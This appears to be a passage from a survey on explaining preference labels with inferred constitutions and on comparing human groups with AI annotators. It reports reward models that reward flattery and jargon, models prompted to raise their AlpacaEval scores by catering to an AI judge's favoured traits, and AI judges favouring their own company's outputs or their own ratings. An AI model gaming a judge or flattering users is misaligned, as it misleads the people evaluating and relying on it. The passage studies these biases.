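Some of the choices that a list of principles fails to reproduce may depend on preferences that are hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 kinds of real-world verdict on texts, such as whether a mathematics answer was accepted or a paper won a prize. They compared models that read the text with models that saw only scores on written criteria and the results of programmed checks. They also estimated what undiscovered criteria might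 add, based on how often further searches found new ones. By their estimate, words can capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. The share that words miss tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement. None of the verdicts compared two chatbot responses, so the percentages may not apply to such comparisons, but they suggest that better principles and executors will still leave some predictable choices unexplained.

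### Many constitutions fit the same labels

Several constitutions can fit a whole dataset, just as several rules fitted the choice of the tuxedo. Findeis and colleagues compare this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for how very different models often fit the same data equally well.

In an example from Clifford and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each ran ICAI on the same PRISM training labels. Language-model executors using the resulting constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels, respectively. DeepSeek's list contains principles about understanding the user's concern, personal fulfilment and interpersonal relationships. GPT-4o-mini's list contains principles favouring responses that invite further discussion, give practical advice on cash flow or suggest regular maintenance. Readers would form quite different pictures of PRISM's annotators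 depending on which list they saw.

The researchers chose these two runs because their scores matched, so the example shows what can happen, but not how often. The executors may also have masked a difference in quality between the two sets of principles. Under majority vote, DeepSeek's principles scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's scored 60.8%. With 400 test pairs, that gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason to try a transparent executor before calling two constitutions equally good.

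### Does a principle describe what moved the annotator?

A principle can predict labels without being anyone's reason for them, as with the rule against sustainability, and Findeis and colleagues say that their method cannot establish causes. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the pair of responses as a treatment and the label as its outcome. As in medicine, researchers see the outcome only for the treatment that the annotator received, so nobody knows whether the person who chose the tuxedo answer would still have chosen it if it had also mentioned thrift shops.

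Findeis and colleagues reply that a reward model may learn a correlated rule anyway, and that the rule is then much harder to find among millions of parameters. A harmful principle that fits the labels is therefore worth investigating. But because many constitutions fit the labels, the absence of a harmful principle from one of them is no evidence that the dataset is clean.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this reply. It studied four reward models trained on one large collection of preference labels. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, when only one response used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. This tendency is weak (a kappa of 0.09), and a list of top principles would probably omit it.

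The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses to contain more of one trait (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and rewrite each result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both carried any side effects of rewriting. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority human judgment more than half the time. Across the five traits, the correlation between having more of the trait and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for one strong reward model.

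Part of the reward models' bias toward jargon may predate their training on these labels, since all four started from existing language models. But labels clearly have some influence, because disagreement with people over jargon fell by 17 percentage points when the researchers trained the models further on pairs in which the jargon-filled response lost.

### Planting rules and rewriting responses

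Researchers can go beyond correlation by creating labels from known rules and checking whether a method recovers those rules, or by changing a response and checking whether the choice changes.

Findeis and colleagues planted rules about cats, colours and ice cream in small synthetic datasets. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* describes a harder test that uses five principles from the original work on constitutional AI. GPT-4o rewrote rejected responses from the harmless half of HH-RLHF to follow one of these principles, and each rewrite was labelled as preferred. Three versions of ICAI reproduced between 92% and 94% of the labels on 50 test pairs.

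A language model rated the recovered principles' similarity to the planted ones at 5.0 to 5.4 out of 10, close to the 5.8 that the planted list scored against itself and well above the 2.2 for an unrelated list. But the version with the most accurate labels, at 94%, scored only 5.0, no higher than the unmodified algorithm. High accuracy was easy to achieve here because every rejected response came from a conversation designed to elicit harm and every preferred one was a corrected version. A single principle against harmful answers could have reproduced most of the labels without distinguishing the five rules.

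Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, avoided this problem by making their planted features nearly independent of one another. They generated 200 cover letters for a software job that varied in 18 known ways, such as years of experience and the prestige of past employers. A language model compared letters in pairs and named the differences, and a statistical model combined its answers. For a feature k and a pair of letters whose scores on it differ by Δ, the model assumes

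P(k is mentioned) = σ(f(Δ) + γ) and P(first letter has more of k, if mentioned) = σ(Δ + β).

Here σ is the same function as in the earlier regressions, and f increases with the size of the difference, regardless of which letter has more of the feature. The term γ accounts for any tendency of the language model to mention some features too readily, and β accounts for any tendency to favour the first letter. A rater model's votes have the same form, with "does not apply" corresponding to a feature the language model doesn't mention, so the approach could help correct for similar biases in a rater model.

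The method recovered all 16 features that Arnaudo and colleagues had set as targets. A strong language model that read all the letters at once, or samples of them, missed some features and merged others. The researchers separately checked whether a feature's scores followed those of a planted feature and whether its name matched, to catch features that were measured correctly but named misleadingly. Their test covers how texts differ but not how anyone chooses between them. *Pando* (2026) addresses choice by fine-tuning language models to follow a known decision tree over ten named fields, then testing whether an AI agent that had seen ten decisions could predict new ones. A similar test with ordinary chatbot responses would show whether a method recovers both the principles and the way they combine.

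Planted rules test the method, but finding out what real annotators respond to requires edited responses. No edit is perfect, because changing one trait of a text always changes something else, so *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats a language model's rewrites as approximations.

Even approximate edits can show that a plausible explanation is wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o explain why a reward model had scored one response above another, for 300 pairs and three reward models. It tested each explanation with two edits. Adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring response should lower its reward. GPT-4o's explanations predicted 75% to 79% of the reward models' choices, but only 35% to 38% passed both tests. If each edit had moved the reward up or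 down at random, a quarter would have passed.

He and colleagues then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that pass. The models' explanations predicted 82% to 92% of the choices but passed both edits less than half the time. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some failures, but the gap between predicting a choice and influencing it is large.

Reward models suit this kind of test because they can score a new text immediately. Human annotators have to make new judgements, but the effort is modest. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed three judgements on each of 100 pairs per trait. To test the sustainability rule in Community Alignment, researchers could add a sentence about renting to the tuxedo answer and to a hundred others like it, then show the original and edited versions to new annotators from the same population.

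### How different is different?

Apart from their wording, separate constitutions for two groups are hard to compare because ICAI's output varies even between runs on a single dataset. Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI six times on AlpacaEval's original labels, and principles in favour of verbose or redundant responses appeared in only three of the six constitutions. Each run used a different random sample of pairs, but all the samples came from the same annotators.

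If a run has an even chance of producing such a principle, a researcher who compared two groups with identical preferences, with one run each, would seem to find half the time that one group likes long answers and the other doesn't. Running the algorithm six times for each group would help. If the principle appeared in every run for one group and in none for the other, chance would be a poor explanation, because even odds would produce that split only about once in 2,000 attempts.

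Researchers can compare constitutions without relying on their wording by applying them all to the same pairs, with the same rater and executor, and counting how often the resulting choices match. Suppose that two runs on experts' labels agree on 79% of pairs, two runs on crowdworkers' labels also agree on 79%, and a run from each group agrees on 77%. The difference between the groups is then barely larger than the difference between runs within a group. If the last figure were 65%, the groups would differ by enough to need an explanation.

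The rater and executor have to stay the same throughout. In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, switching from a language model to majority vote while keeping the same principles changed 27% of choices, which is likely more than the difference between many groups of people. Repeated runs on the same labels measure only the method's instability, and a small group adds sampling error.

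## Comparing groups of human annotators

To compare groups, researchers need to know who gave each label. PRISM and Community Alignment provide an anonymous identifier for each annotator and details such as age and country. Researchers can then infer rules separately for each group and test them on another group's labels. They can also score all groups on the same traits, or fit one statistical model whose coefficients vary by person or group.

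### Swapping constitutions

Findeis and colleagues took the first approach with two Chatbot Arena users, selected because their preferences differed. User A had given 12 labels and user B 9. ICAI generated a constitution of three principles for each user, and GPT-4o then applied each constitution to both sets of labels.

Findeis and colleagues also studied two groups of PRISM participants, each born in a different region. Group A ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than participants did overall, and group B ranked Llama-2-7b lower. Findeis and colleagues do not name the regions, but they are probably Africa and Asia, since Kirk and colleagues report that Mistral-7b gained seven places among participants from Africa and Llama-7b lost seven among those from Asia. To find out why the groups' rankings differed from the overall ones, Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI on 30 pairs in which group A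 preferred Mistral-7b to another model and 80 pairs in which group B preferred another model to Llama-2-7b.

The table shows average agreement with the labels over six runs.

| Labels | Own constitution | No constitution | Other user's or group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12) | 93% | 83% | 83% |
| User B (9) | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| PRISM group A (30) | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| PRISM group B (80) | 61% | 57% | 38% |

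In every row, the constitution written from the same labels does best. However, it adds only about one correct label for user A and half a label for user B. The users' principles also reflect what they asked about. User A's constitutions favour responses that explain a joke's wordplay or get the history of the Beatles right, while user B's favour stories with a proper ending and a consistently dark tone. These differences don't show that the users' preferences conflict.

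The PRISM groups seem to differ more clearly. "Select the response that is concise and to the point" appears in group A's best, median and worst constitutions. Group B's constitutions vary more, but several include rules favoring detailed descriptions or steps. Findeis and colleagues conclude that group A strongly prefers concise responses. This is unusual for PRISM, where annotators overall tended to choose the longer response.

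### Do the rules describe the people or the models?

The way Findeis and colleagues selected the pairs leaves another explanation open. Mistral-7b wins all 30 of group A's pairs, and Llama-2-7b loses all 80 of group B's. Always selecting Mistral-7b's response would therefore reproduce all of group A's labels. A rule favoring any trait that sets Mistral-7b's responses apart would also match the labels well, even if group A did not care about that trait. Feedback Forensics deliberately uses labels like these to describe models.

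The contrast between the groups could arise in the same way. Suppose Mistral-7b and Llama-2-7b both write more concisely than most other models in PRISM. ICAI would then find a rule for brevity where Mistral-7b wins and a rule for detail where Llama-2-7b loses, even if one person had labelled all the pairs. This would also explain why group A's constitution scores only 38% on group B's labels, because a rule for brevity would often pick Llama-2-7b, which lost every time.

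Group A may prefer concise responses, and this may be why it ranked Mistral-7b so highly. Researchers could test this with a control group of people born elsewhere who also chose Mistral-7b over another model. They would match the control group's pairs to group A's by topic and rejected model, then run ICAI with the same settings. If the control group's constitutions favoured brevity just as often, brevity would be a trait of Mistral-7b's responses and not a distinctive preference of group A. Researchers could also compare the two groups on pairs without Mistral-7b. If group A generally prefers brevity, it should choose the more concise response more often than the control group on those pairs too.

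Findeis and colleagues also tested each constitution on the pairs that had produced it, because they had too few pairs to set some aside. ICAI keeps the principles that best match those labels, and some will match by luck. A principle that applies to all 30 pairs but is unrelated to the labels has a 5% chance of matching at least 20 of them, so about five of 100 such principles would look useful. Findeis and colleagues consider this acceptable for explaining existing data, but a claim about a region's preferences should also hold for new labels.

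Even with separate test pairs, the samples would be small. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error with 30 pairs is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.18,

or 18 percentage points. With 80 pairs it is 11 points. The standard deviations in the paper are only 1 to 5 points for the PRISM study, but they show how much results vary between runs, not how much they would vary with other people and prompts. Group B's own constitution beats no constitution by just 4 points, which is three or four pairs.

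The regional differences in rank may be partly due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 participants were so noisy that the top ten models had fairly similar chances of ranking first. They also picked the two seven-place shifts from many combinations of model and region, and the largest differences in a noisy comparison tend to be exaggerated.

### Scoring every group against the same rules

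The second approach is to score both groups on a shared list of traits, as Findeis did with the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref. Even when both groups have labelled the same pairs, researchers need to test the difference between their scores. Suppose politeness has a kappa of 0.20 in one group and 0.10 in the other, each with a margin of error of 0.15. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is 0.10 with a margin of error of √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, so the groups may well have the same preference. Researchers couldn't conclude that politeness matters only to the first group, even though only that group's score differs significantly from zero.

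OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the judgments of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with a full set of rules rather than a list of traits. The rules were the Model Spec, which OpenAI publishes to describe how its models should behave. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preferences, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

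People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on principles such as fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec's rules, so the 80% does not measure agreement with the Spec alone. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributes. The default annotator provides this baseline for ICAI.

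OpenAI then used the disagreements to infer changes to the Spec. In an automated procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In a second procedure, a researcher proposed changes after reading participants' feedback, and a model checked whether their written reasons supported each proposal. The researcher recognised that participants would want attention paid to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated procedure missed this. The automated procedure is easier to extend to larger groups. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it does not know whether they would have endorsed them.

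That project looked for preferences that participants shared. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published more of the disagreements among participants in *CoVal*. Participants ranked the responses to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

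Hitzig and colleagues combined the ratings into a score and tested it on new responses. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers first averaged participants' rankings, the score matched about 75% of the resulting comparisons. Averaging removes random errors, but it also removes disagreements between people, which no single score can reproduce. The test was also difficult because people were comparing a popular response with two rewritten versions of it.

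A shorter set of at most four compatible criteria per prompt predicted the average ranking about equally well. But Hitzig and colleagues warn that this shorter set often reflects the dominant views among participants, so matching the average does not show that a set of rules represents the minority. To compare groups, researchers could use the prewritten criteria, which several people rated. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it.

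### A separate coefficient for each annotator

Movva and colleagues took the third approach with Community Alignment, where many annotators labelled enough pairs to study individually. Their basic regression gives a feature, such as list format, the same coefficient for everyone. The extended version gives each annotator a separate coefficient:

Pr(first response preferred) = σ(α + βₐ·z + γ·ℓ), where βₐ ~ N(β, τ²).

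As before, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length. In the second part, the annotators' coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. Statisticians call this a random-slopes model. If τ is zero, all annotators respond to the feature in the same way. A larger τ means they differ more.

The researchers first fit a regression for each annotator, which gives an estimated coefficient and its standard error. They then estimate β and τ from these results. The standard deviation of the estimated coefficients would exaggerate the differences between people because it includes estimation error. For example, if the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5 and each had a standard error of 0.3, the true coefficients would have a standard deviation of about √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4.

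The table lists the five features on which annotators varied most and one on which they hardly varied. The last column uses the normal distribution to estimate how many annotators have a preference opposite to the average.

| Feature | Mean (β) | Standard deviation (τ) | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses paragraphs, not a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts text in prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
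| Gives practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasizes sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Does not discuss food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators vary most on whether they prefer paragraphs or lists. Most prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. (The table's 19% comes from rounded figures.) Nearly all annotators prefer practical suggestions to some degree, but they differ in how strongly. They are more evenly split on food, but their preferences are so weak that the split hardly matters.

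These percentages depend on assuming a normal distribution, which would fit poorly if annotators formed two distinct camps. The order of the features seems fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues randomly split the annotators in half and ranked 31 features by τ in each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

### From individual differences to group differences

To look for differences between groups, Movva and colleagues returned to the regression with one coefficient for everyone and added an adjustment for each group:

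Pr(first response preferred) = σ(α + (β + δ_g)·z + γ·ℓ).

δ_g is the difference between group g's coefficient and the shared coefficient. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether adding the δ_g terms improves the fit by more than the extra parameters would by chance.

After correcting for testing many features, the researchers found 17 significant differences across five annotator characteristics. The effect of using paragraphs rather than lists varied with age, gender and education. The effects of five features varied by country, including sustainability and advice to make cautious choices that respect authority. The effects of five features also varied with political views, most clearly for cultural or spiritual reflections.

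The published table of these results contains only p-values, so it doesn't show which gender likes lists more or by how much. With so many labels, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The results for country come only from conversations in English, so we can learn little from them about how, for example, Italians judge responses in Italian.

The group regression also has no term for individual annotators, so it treats 100 labels from one person the same as one label from each of 100 people. If the most active annotators in one country happen to like paragraphs, their personal taste can show up in the results as a national preference.

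Suppose each of two groups contains 50 people, whose coefficients for paragraphs have a standard deviation of 0.42. Even with no difference between the wider populations, the two averages could easily differ by

1.96 × 0.42 × √(2/50) = 0.16.

The researchers would have to recruit more people to reduce this margin, since collecting more labels from the same people would not reduce it. A better test would combine the two regressions, with a mean for each group and individual variation around it.

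### Personalising one feature

Developers can also use the random-slopes model to decide what to personalise. Movva and colleagues chose to personalise whether responses use paragraphs or lists because annotators disagreed about it and a wrong guess does little harm. Personalising political or moral content could create an echo chamber, in which a chatbot mostly confirms what the user already believes.

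They first fitted a shared model to annotators who had given few labels. For each of the more active annotators, they then adjusted only the coefficient for paragraphs, using 1 to 16 of that annotator's conversations, and tested the result on the rest.

A few conversations provide weak evidence, so the method starts from the shared coefficient and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Suppose an annotator's labels suggest a coefficient of +0.5, in favour of paragraphs, with a standard error of 0.6. The shared mean is −0.37 and the standard deviation between people is 0.42. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives

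(0.5/0.6² − 0.37/0.42²) / (1/0.6² + 1/0.42²) = −0.08.

The model would therefore predict that this annotator is almost indifferent between paragraphs and lists. With more labels, the standard error would shrink and the estimate would move closer to the one based on the annotator's choices alone.

With 16 conversations, personalising this feature improved the AUC, the measure of prediction used earlier, by up to 1.1%. The gain was statistically significant but small, as expected, because only one coefficient changed and most people already share the majority's preference. With only a few conversations, choosing those in which the responses differed most in their use of paragraphs worked better than choosing at random. Movva and colleagues accept that methods which personalise everything may predict better, but users and developers cannot see and limit what those methods change.

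### How similar groups can appear different

Groups often ask about different subjects. Kirk and colleagues found that older PRISM participants talked about travel and elections more than younger ones did, and that participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. Of the links they estimated between topics and personal characteristics, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

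In an invented example, older and younger annotators have identical preferences. Both groups choose the more detailed response 70% of the time for travel questions and 40% of the time for questions about politics. Each group labels 100 pairs.

| Group | Travel pairs | Politics pairs | More detailed response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 | 20 | 56 + 8 = 64 |
| Younger | 20 | 80 | 14 + 32 = 46 |

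The older group appears to like detail, with a kappa of 0.28, and the younger group appears to dislike it slightly, with a kappa of −0.08. ICAI might well generate opposite principles for them. But the groups don't differ within either topic. The difference also disappears when both topics get equal weight, with the more detailed response winning 55% of the time in each group.

This correction is possible only if the groups have topics in common, as they often do in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts from varied participants, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Participants' preferences still differed when the question was the same, so differences in topic do not explain all the disagreement.

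Groups can see different responses even when the prompts match. At the start of a PRISM conversation, participants compare responses from up to four different models. The model they rate highest then writes both responses in every later turn. If one group initially prefers a blunt model and another prefers a cautious one, the two groups will compare different kinds of response for the rest of their conversations. Restricting the analysis to opening turns avoids this problem.

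The format of the labels also matters. PRISM uses ratings because they show how strongly people prefer a response and because researchers can convert them into rankings, but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider requires more thought, which makes a person's answers less consistent, and that people use the scale differently. When ranking models, Kirk and colleagues counted ratings within five points of each other as ties. If one person rates two responses 90 and 86 and another rates them 90 and 60, both prefer the first response, but only the second person's preference counts. Under this rule, a group that uses a narrow part of the scale would contribute fewer labels, mostly from pairs with large differences.

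People may also apply different standards when they rate responses than when they choose between them. Findeis and colleagues cite evidence that annotators pay more attention to accuracy when they compare two responses than when they rate them. A difference between a group that gave ratings and a group that chose between pairs might therefore come from the format. Ideally, both groups would use the same format, or a sample of annotators from each group would use both.

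Testing many traits will produce some differences by chance. With 40 independent traits and a 5% significance level, researchers should expect two false differences between identical groups, and they have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If they compare people by country, age, gender, education and politics, they run 200 tests and should expect ten false differences. The correction that Movva and colleagues used divides the significance level by the number of features tested, so 40 traits would require a p-value below 0.00125. This makes false differences rare but can hide real ones, so researchers could instead look for differences in one half of the annotators and test them in the other half.

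### Group averages and stereotypes

A real difference between two groups may still be little help in predicting what one member prefers. Suppose the average coefficient for paragraphs is 0.2 higher in one country than in another, and the standard deviation within each country is 0.42. If researchers pick one person at random from each country, the person from the country with the higher average has the higher coefficient only 63% of the time. A few of a user's own choices would help a chatbot decide between paragraphs and a list more than the user's nationality would.

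PRISM provides a similar example with models instead of traits. In Kirk and colleagues' representative US sample, the model that participants were most likely to choose in the opening turn had only a 45% chance of receiving the highest rating when compared with other models. A rule that describes "American preferences" would thus misdescribe many Americans.

The choice of annotators can also hide a minority's preferences. In simulations with the US sample, Kirk and colleagues let different sets of 100 people choose a model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the chosen model tended to suit the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative sample, but suited non-white people less well.

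Findeis and colleagues warn that explanations of demographic preferences are especially open to misuse. Since several constitutions can fit the same labels, someone could select the one that supports a prejudice and present it as a finding about a whole group. Their software therefore displays a warning whenever it generates a constitution. In the PRISM study, participants from one region chose Mistral-7b in 30 selected pairs, and its responses in those pairs tended to be concise. These labels don't establish that people from that region prefer concise answers in general.

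## Comparing AI annotators with people and with each other

An AI annotator can label the same pairs that people have labelled, which removes the differences in topic and response that make groups of people hard to compare. Using AI annotators also creates a new difficulty, because another AI model usually determines which response shows a trait, and the two models may have similar preferences.

### What people let pass

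In 2024, Li and colleagues compared Arena users with 32 language models on about 5,200 conversations. They asked each model which of two responses was better, read its choice from the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B", and averaged over both orders of the responses. They fitted their regression on 29 properties separately for people and for each model. The table shows how often a response would win if it differed from the other only in having fewer errors of one kind.

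| Fewer errors that are... | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| minor | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| moderate | 52% | 58% | 56% |
| severe | 63% | 76% | 65% |

People seem to forgive errors, but they may have missed them. GPT-4-Turbo had a reference answer when it listed the errors in each response, while Arena users often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Showing users the errors and letting them vote again would reveal whether they had missed the errors or didn't mind them.

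People also disliked responses that admitted a limit, especially when the request was unsafe or conversational, and preferred responses that supported opinions they had expressed. When a request contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo most favoured correcting it, whereas people favoured relevance. For creative writing and everyday tasks, people and GPT-4-Turbo favoured the same three properties most: novelty, no severe errors and respect for the user's constraints.

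Similarity between models depended mainly on their size. The average correlation between preference weights was 0.83 for two models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, 0.88 for two with more than 30 billion, and 0.74 for one model from each group. Models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families. Tuning a model into a chatbot changed its preferences little. The correlation between a model and its tuned versions was at least 0.84, except for one small model whose choices were too erratic to fit well. Tuning mostly made the choices more decisive. For Mistral-7B, the typical odds between "A" and "B" rose from about 2.5:1 to more than 200:1.

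Li and colleagues then used the weights to shift scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. They instructed chat models to give answers with the three properties that the judge favoured most for each kind of request. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 82%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, no model gained more than 3 points, perhaps because good answers already had the properties it favoured. Scores were easier to lower, and GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with itself as the judge fell to 22% when it followed the three least favoured properties.

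This is stronger evidence than a regression, because the researchers changed the responses and the verdicts changed with them. The only human judges were two members of the research team, who rated 80 prompts. In those ratings, no model gained more than 3 wins, but one lost 16.

### Later models agree with one another more than with people

Wedgwood and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using features found by a sparse autoencoder. They confirmed that people favour refusals less than models do. The effect of fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request on a response's win rate was about 6 points lower with Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. A difference in how GPT-5.1 and people judge refusals may account for part of this apparent favouritism, because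 the feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response.

The three models agreed with one another about 82% of the time and with people only 68% to 71% of the time. Accidental errors could produce this gap even if models and people had the same preferences. Suppose each model picks the wrong response by accident in 10% of pairs and each person does so in 25%. Two models would then agree 82% of the time, and a model and a person would agree 70% of the time. Two people would agree 62.5% of the time, which is not far from the 65.7% measured on AlpacaEval.

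A reversed preference is more informative than a weakened one, because accidents can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. For example, one feature was a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes rather than on flexibility and uncertainty. It raised a response's win rate with all three models and lowered it with people.

The same study found a larger disagreement on Reddit questions about academic life and the law, where GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 appeared to prefer long, formal academic advice and to dislike legal advice that pointed to outside resources, while users preferred the opposite. Reversing all the Reddit labels would raise agreement to about 70%, the same as on the main dataset. A coding error that flipped the labels could therefore have produced these findings, and researchers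 should rule it out before relying on them.

### Experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo

MultiPref allows a finer comparison because experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo all labelled the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 of these pairs with Feedback Forensics. To check how stable the results were, they split each human group's labels into two sets, with one label per pair in each. The table shows the five traits whose strength differed most between columns. Strength combines agreement beyond chance with coverage.

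| Trait | Experts, set 1 | Experts, set 2 | Crowdworkers, set 1 | Crowdworkers, set 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Is more concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Uses more bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

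All the annotators rewarded and penalised the same traits. The experts' preferences were the weakest and GPT-4-Turbo's the strongest. Two sets from the same group never differed by more than 0.02.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo may follow simpler heuristics than people do, so a list of simple traits explains more of its choices. Crowdworkers may likewise follow simpler heuristics than experts. But GPT-4-Turbo may just be more consistent. If all the annotators had the same preferences and differed only in how often they made random errors, each annotator's errors would shrink every trait's strength by the same factor.

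Findeis and colleagues did not test this, but ratios of their published figures give a rough check. The ratios below use the average of each group's two sets.

| Trait | Experts ÷ GPT-4-Turbo | Crowdworkers ÷ GPT-4-Turbo | Experts ÷ crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Is more concise | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
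| Uses more bold and italics | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Uses more formal language | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

In the first column, four ratios are fairly close to 0.8, the value expected if the experts made mistakes in an extra 10% of their labels. Formal language doesn't fit, because a factor of 0.8 would make the experts' strength about 0.14, not 0.105. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference, even allowing for rounding in the published figures, since the sampling error of each strength is only around 0.006.

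The second column is even harder to explain by consistency. Crowdworkers match GPT-4-Turbo almost exactly on length but fall well below it on bold text and formal language. If GPT-4-Turbo were only more consistent, its figures would be higher for all five traits. It seems to have an additional preference for answers that look formal and well formatted.

Findeis and colleagues chose these five traits out of 40 because they differed most. A trait as weak as formal language is included only if its ratio is unusually low, so the other 35 may fit a single factor better. Verbosity and concision are also nearly the same trait measured twice. The strengths of all 40 traits would allow a proper test.

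Experts' preferences look much like crowdworkers', but are all 6% to 16% weaker. Random mistakes could explain this, though it would be odd if experts were more careless. Experts may instead pay more attention to something the traits miss, such as technical accuracy, which the rater model judges poorly. If accuracy is unrelated to style, the more accurate response will be the wordier one about as often as the shorter one, so attention to accuracy would weaken every measured style preference by a similar proportion, just as random mistakes would. Asking annotators to label some pairs twice would distinguish the two explanations, because an expert who cares about accuracy should make the same choice again, while an accidental choice would often change.

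Consistency can also make an AI annotator look more representative than it is. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decision tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro's scores correlated more strongly with human evaluators' scores than those evaluators' scores did with one another. But DeepSeek rated the best models too high and the worst too low. *EuroExec* attributes the strong correlation to this exaggeration and calls DeepSeek's evaluations "too crisp".

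### When the rater shares the annotator's taste

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of rater model can bias a comparison in favour of one annotator. GPT-4o rated pairs of responses from two safety datasets on 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For pairs where at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, the researchers counted how often each annotator chose the other response. On the harmless half of HH-RLHF, people did so in 28.9% of these pairs, DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3% and GPT-4o in 0.65%. Buyl and colleagues say GPT-4o's rate was so low because it was agreeing with its own ratings.

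The same problem affects the early results on errors. GPT-4-Turbo listed the errors and was also one of the 32 annotators, so its 76% for severe errors partly measures agreement with itself, and any error it missed could not count against it.

Feedback Forensics used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater to study GPT-4-Turbo. This avoids having a model agree with itself, but models from different companies can still have similar preferences. Suppose that formal language affects neither GPT-4-Turbo's preferences nor people's, and that in a fifth of pairs the rater can't identify the more formal response and marks the one it prefers overall. Suppose also that GPT-4-Turbo shares the rater's overall preference 82% of the time and people share it 70% of the time, as in the agreement figures for newer models. Formal language would then have a kappa of 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.13 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2 × 0.40 =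 0.08 for people. The ratio of people's kappa to GPT-4-Turbo's would be about 0.6, as it was for the experts in MultiPref.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this explanation less likely for formal language and more worrying for accuracy. In the study, 21 AI models compared the responses in 50,013 pairs on 87 attributes, one attribute at a time and with the responses shown in both orders, which took 182.7 million requests. Each model also chose the better response overall. If a model's attribute judgments follow its overall preference, two models that prefer different responses should also disagree about the attributes.

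| Attribute | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement when the two models prefer different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 97% | 96% |
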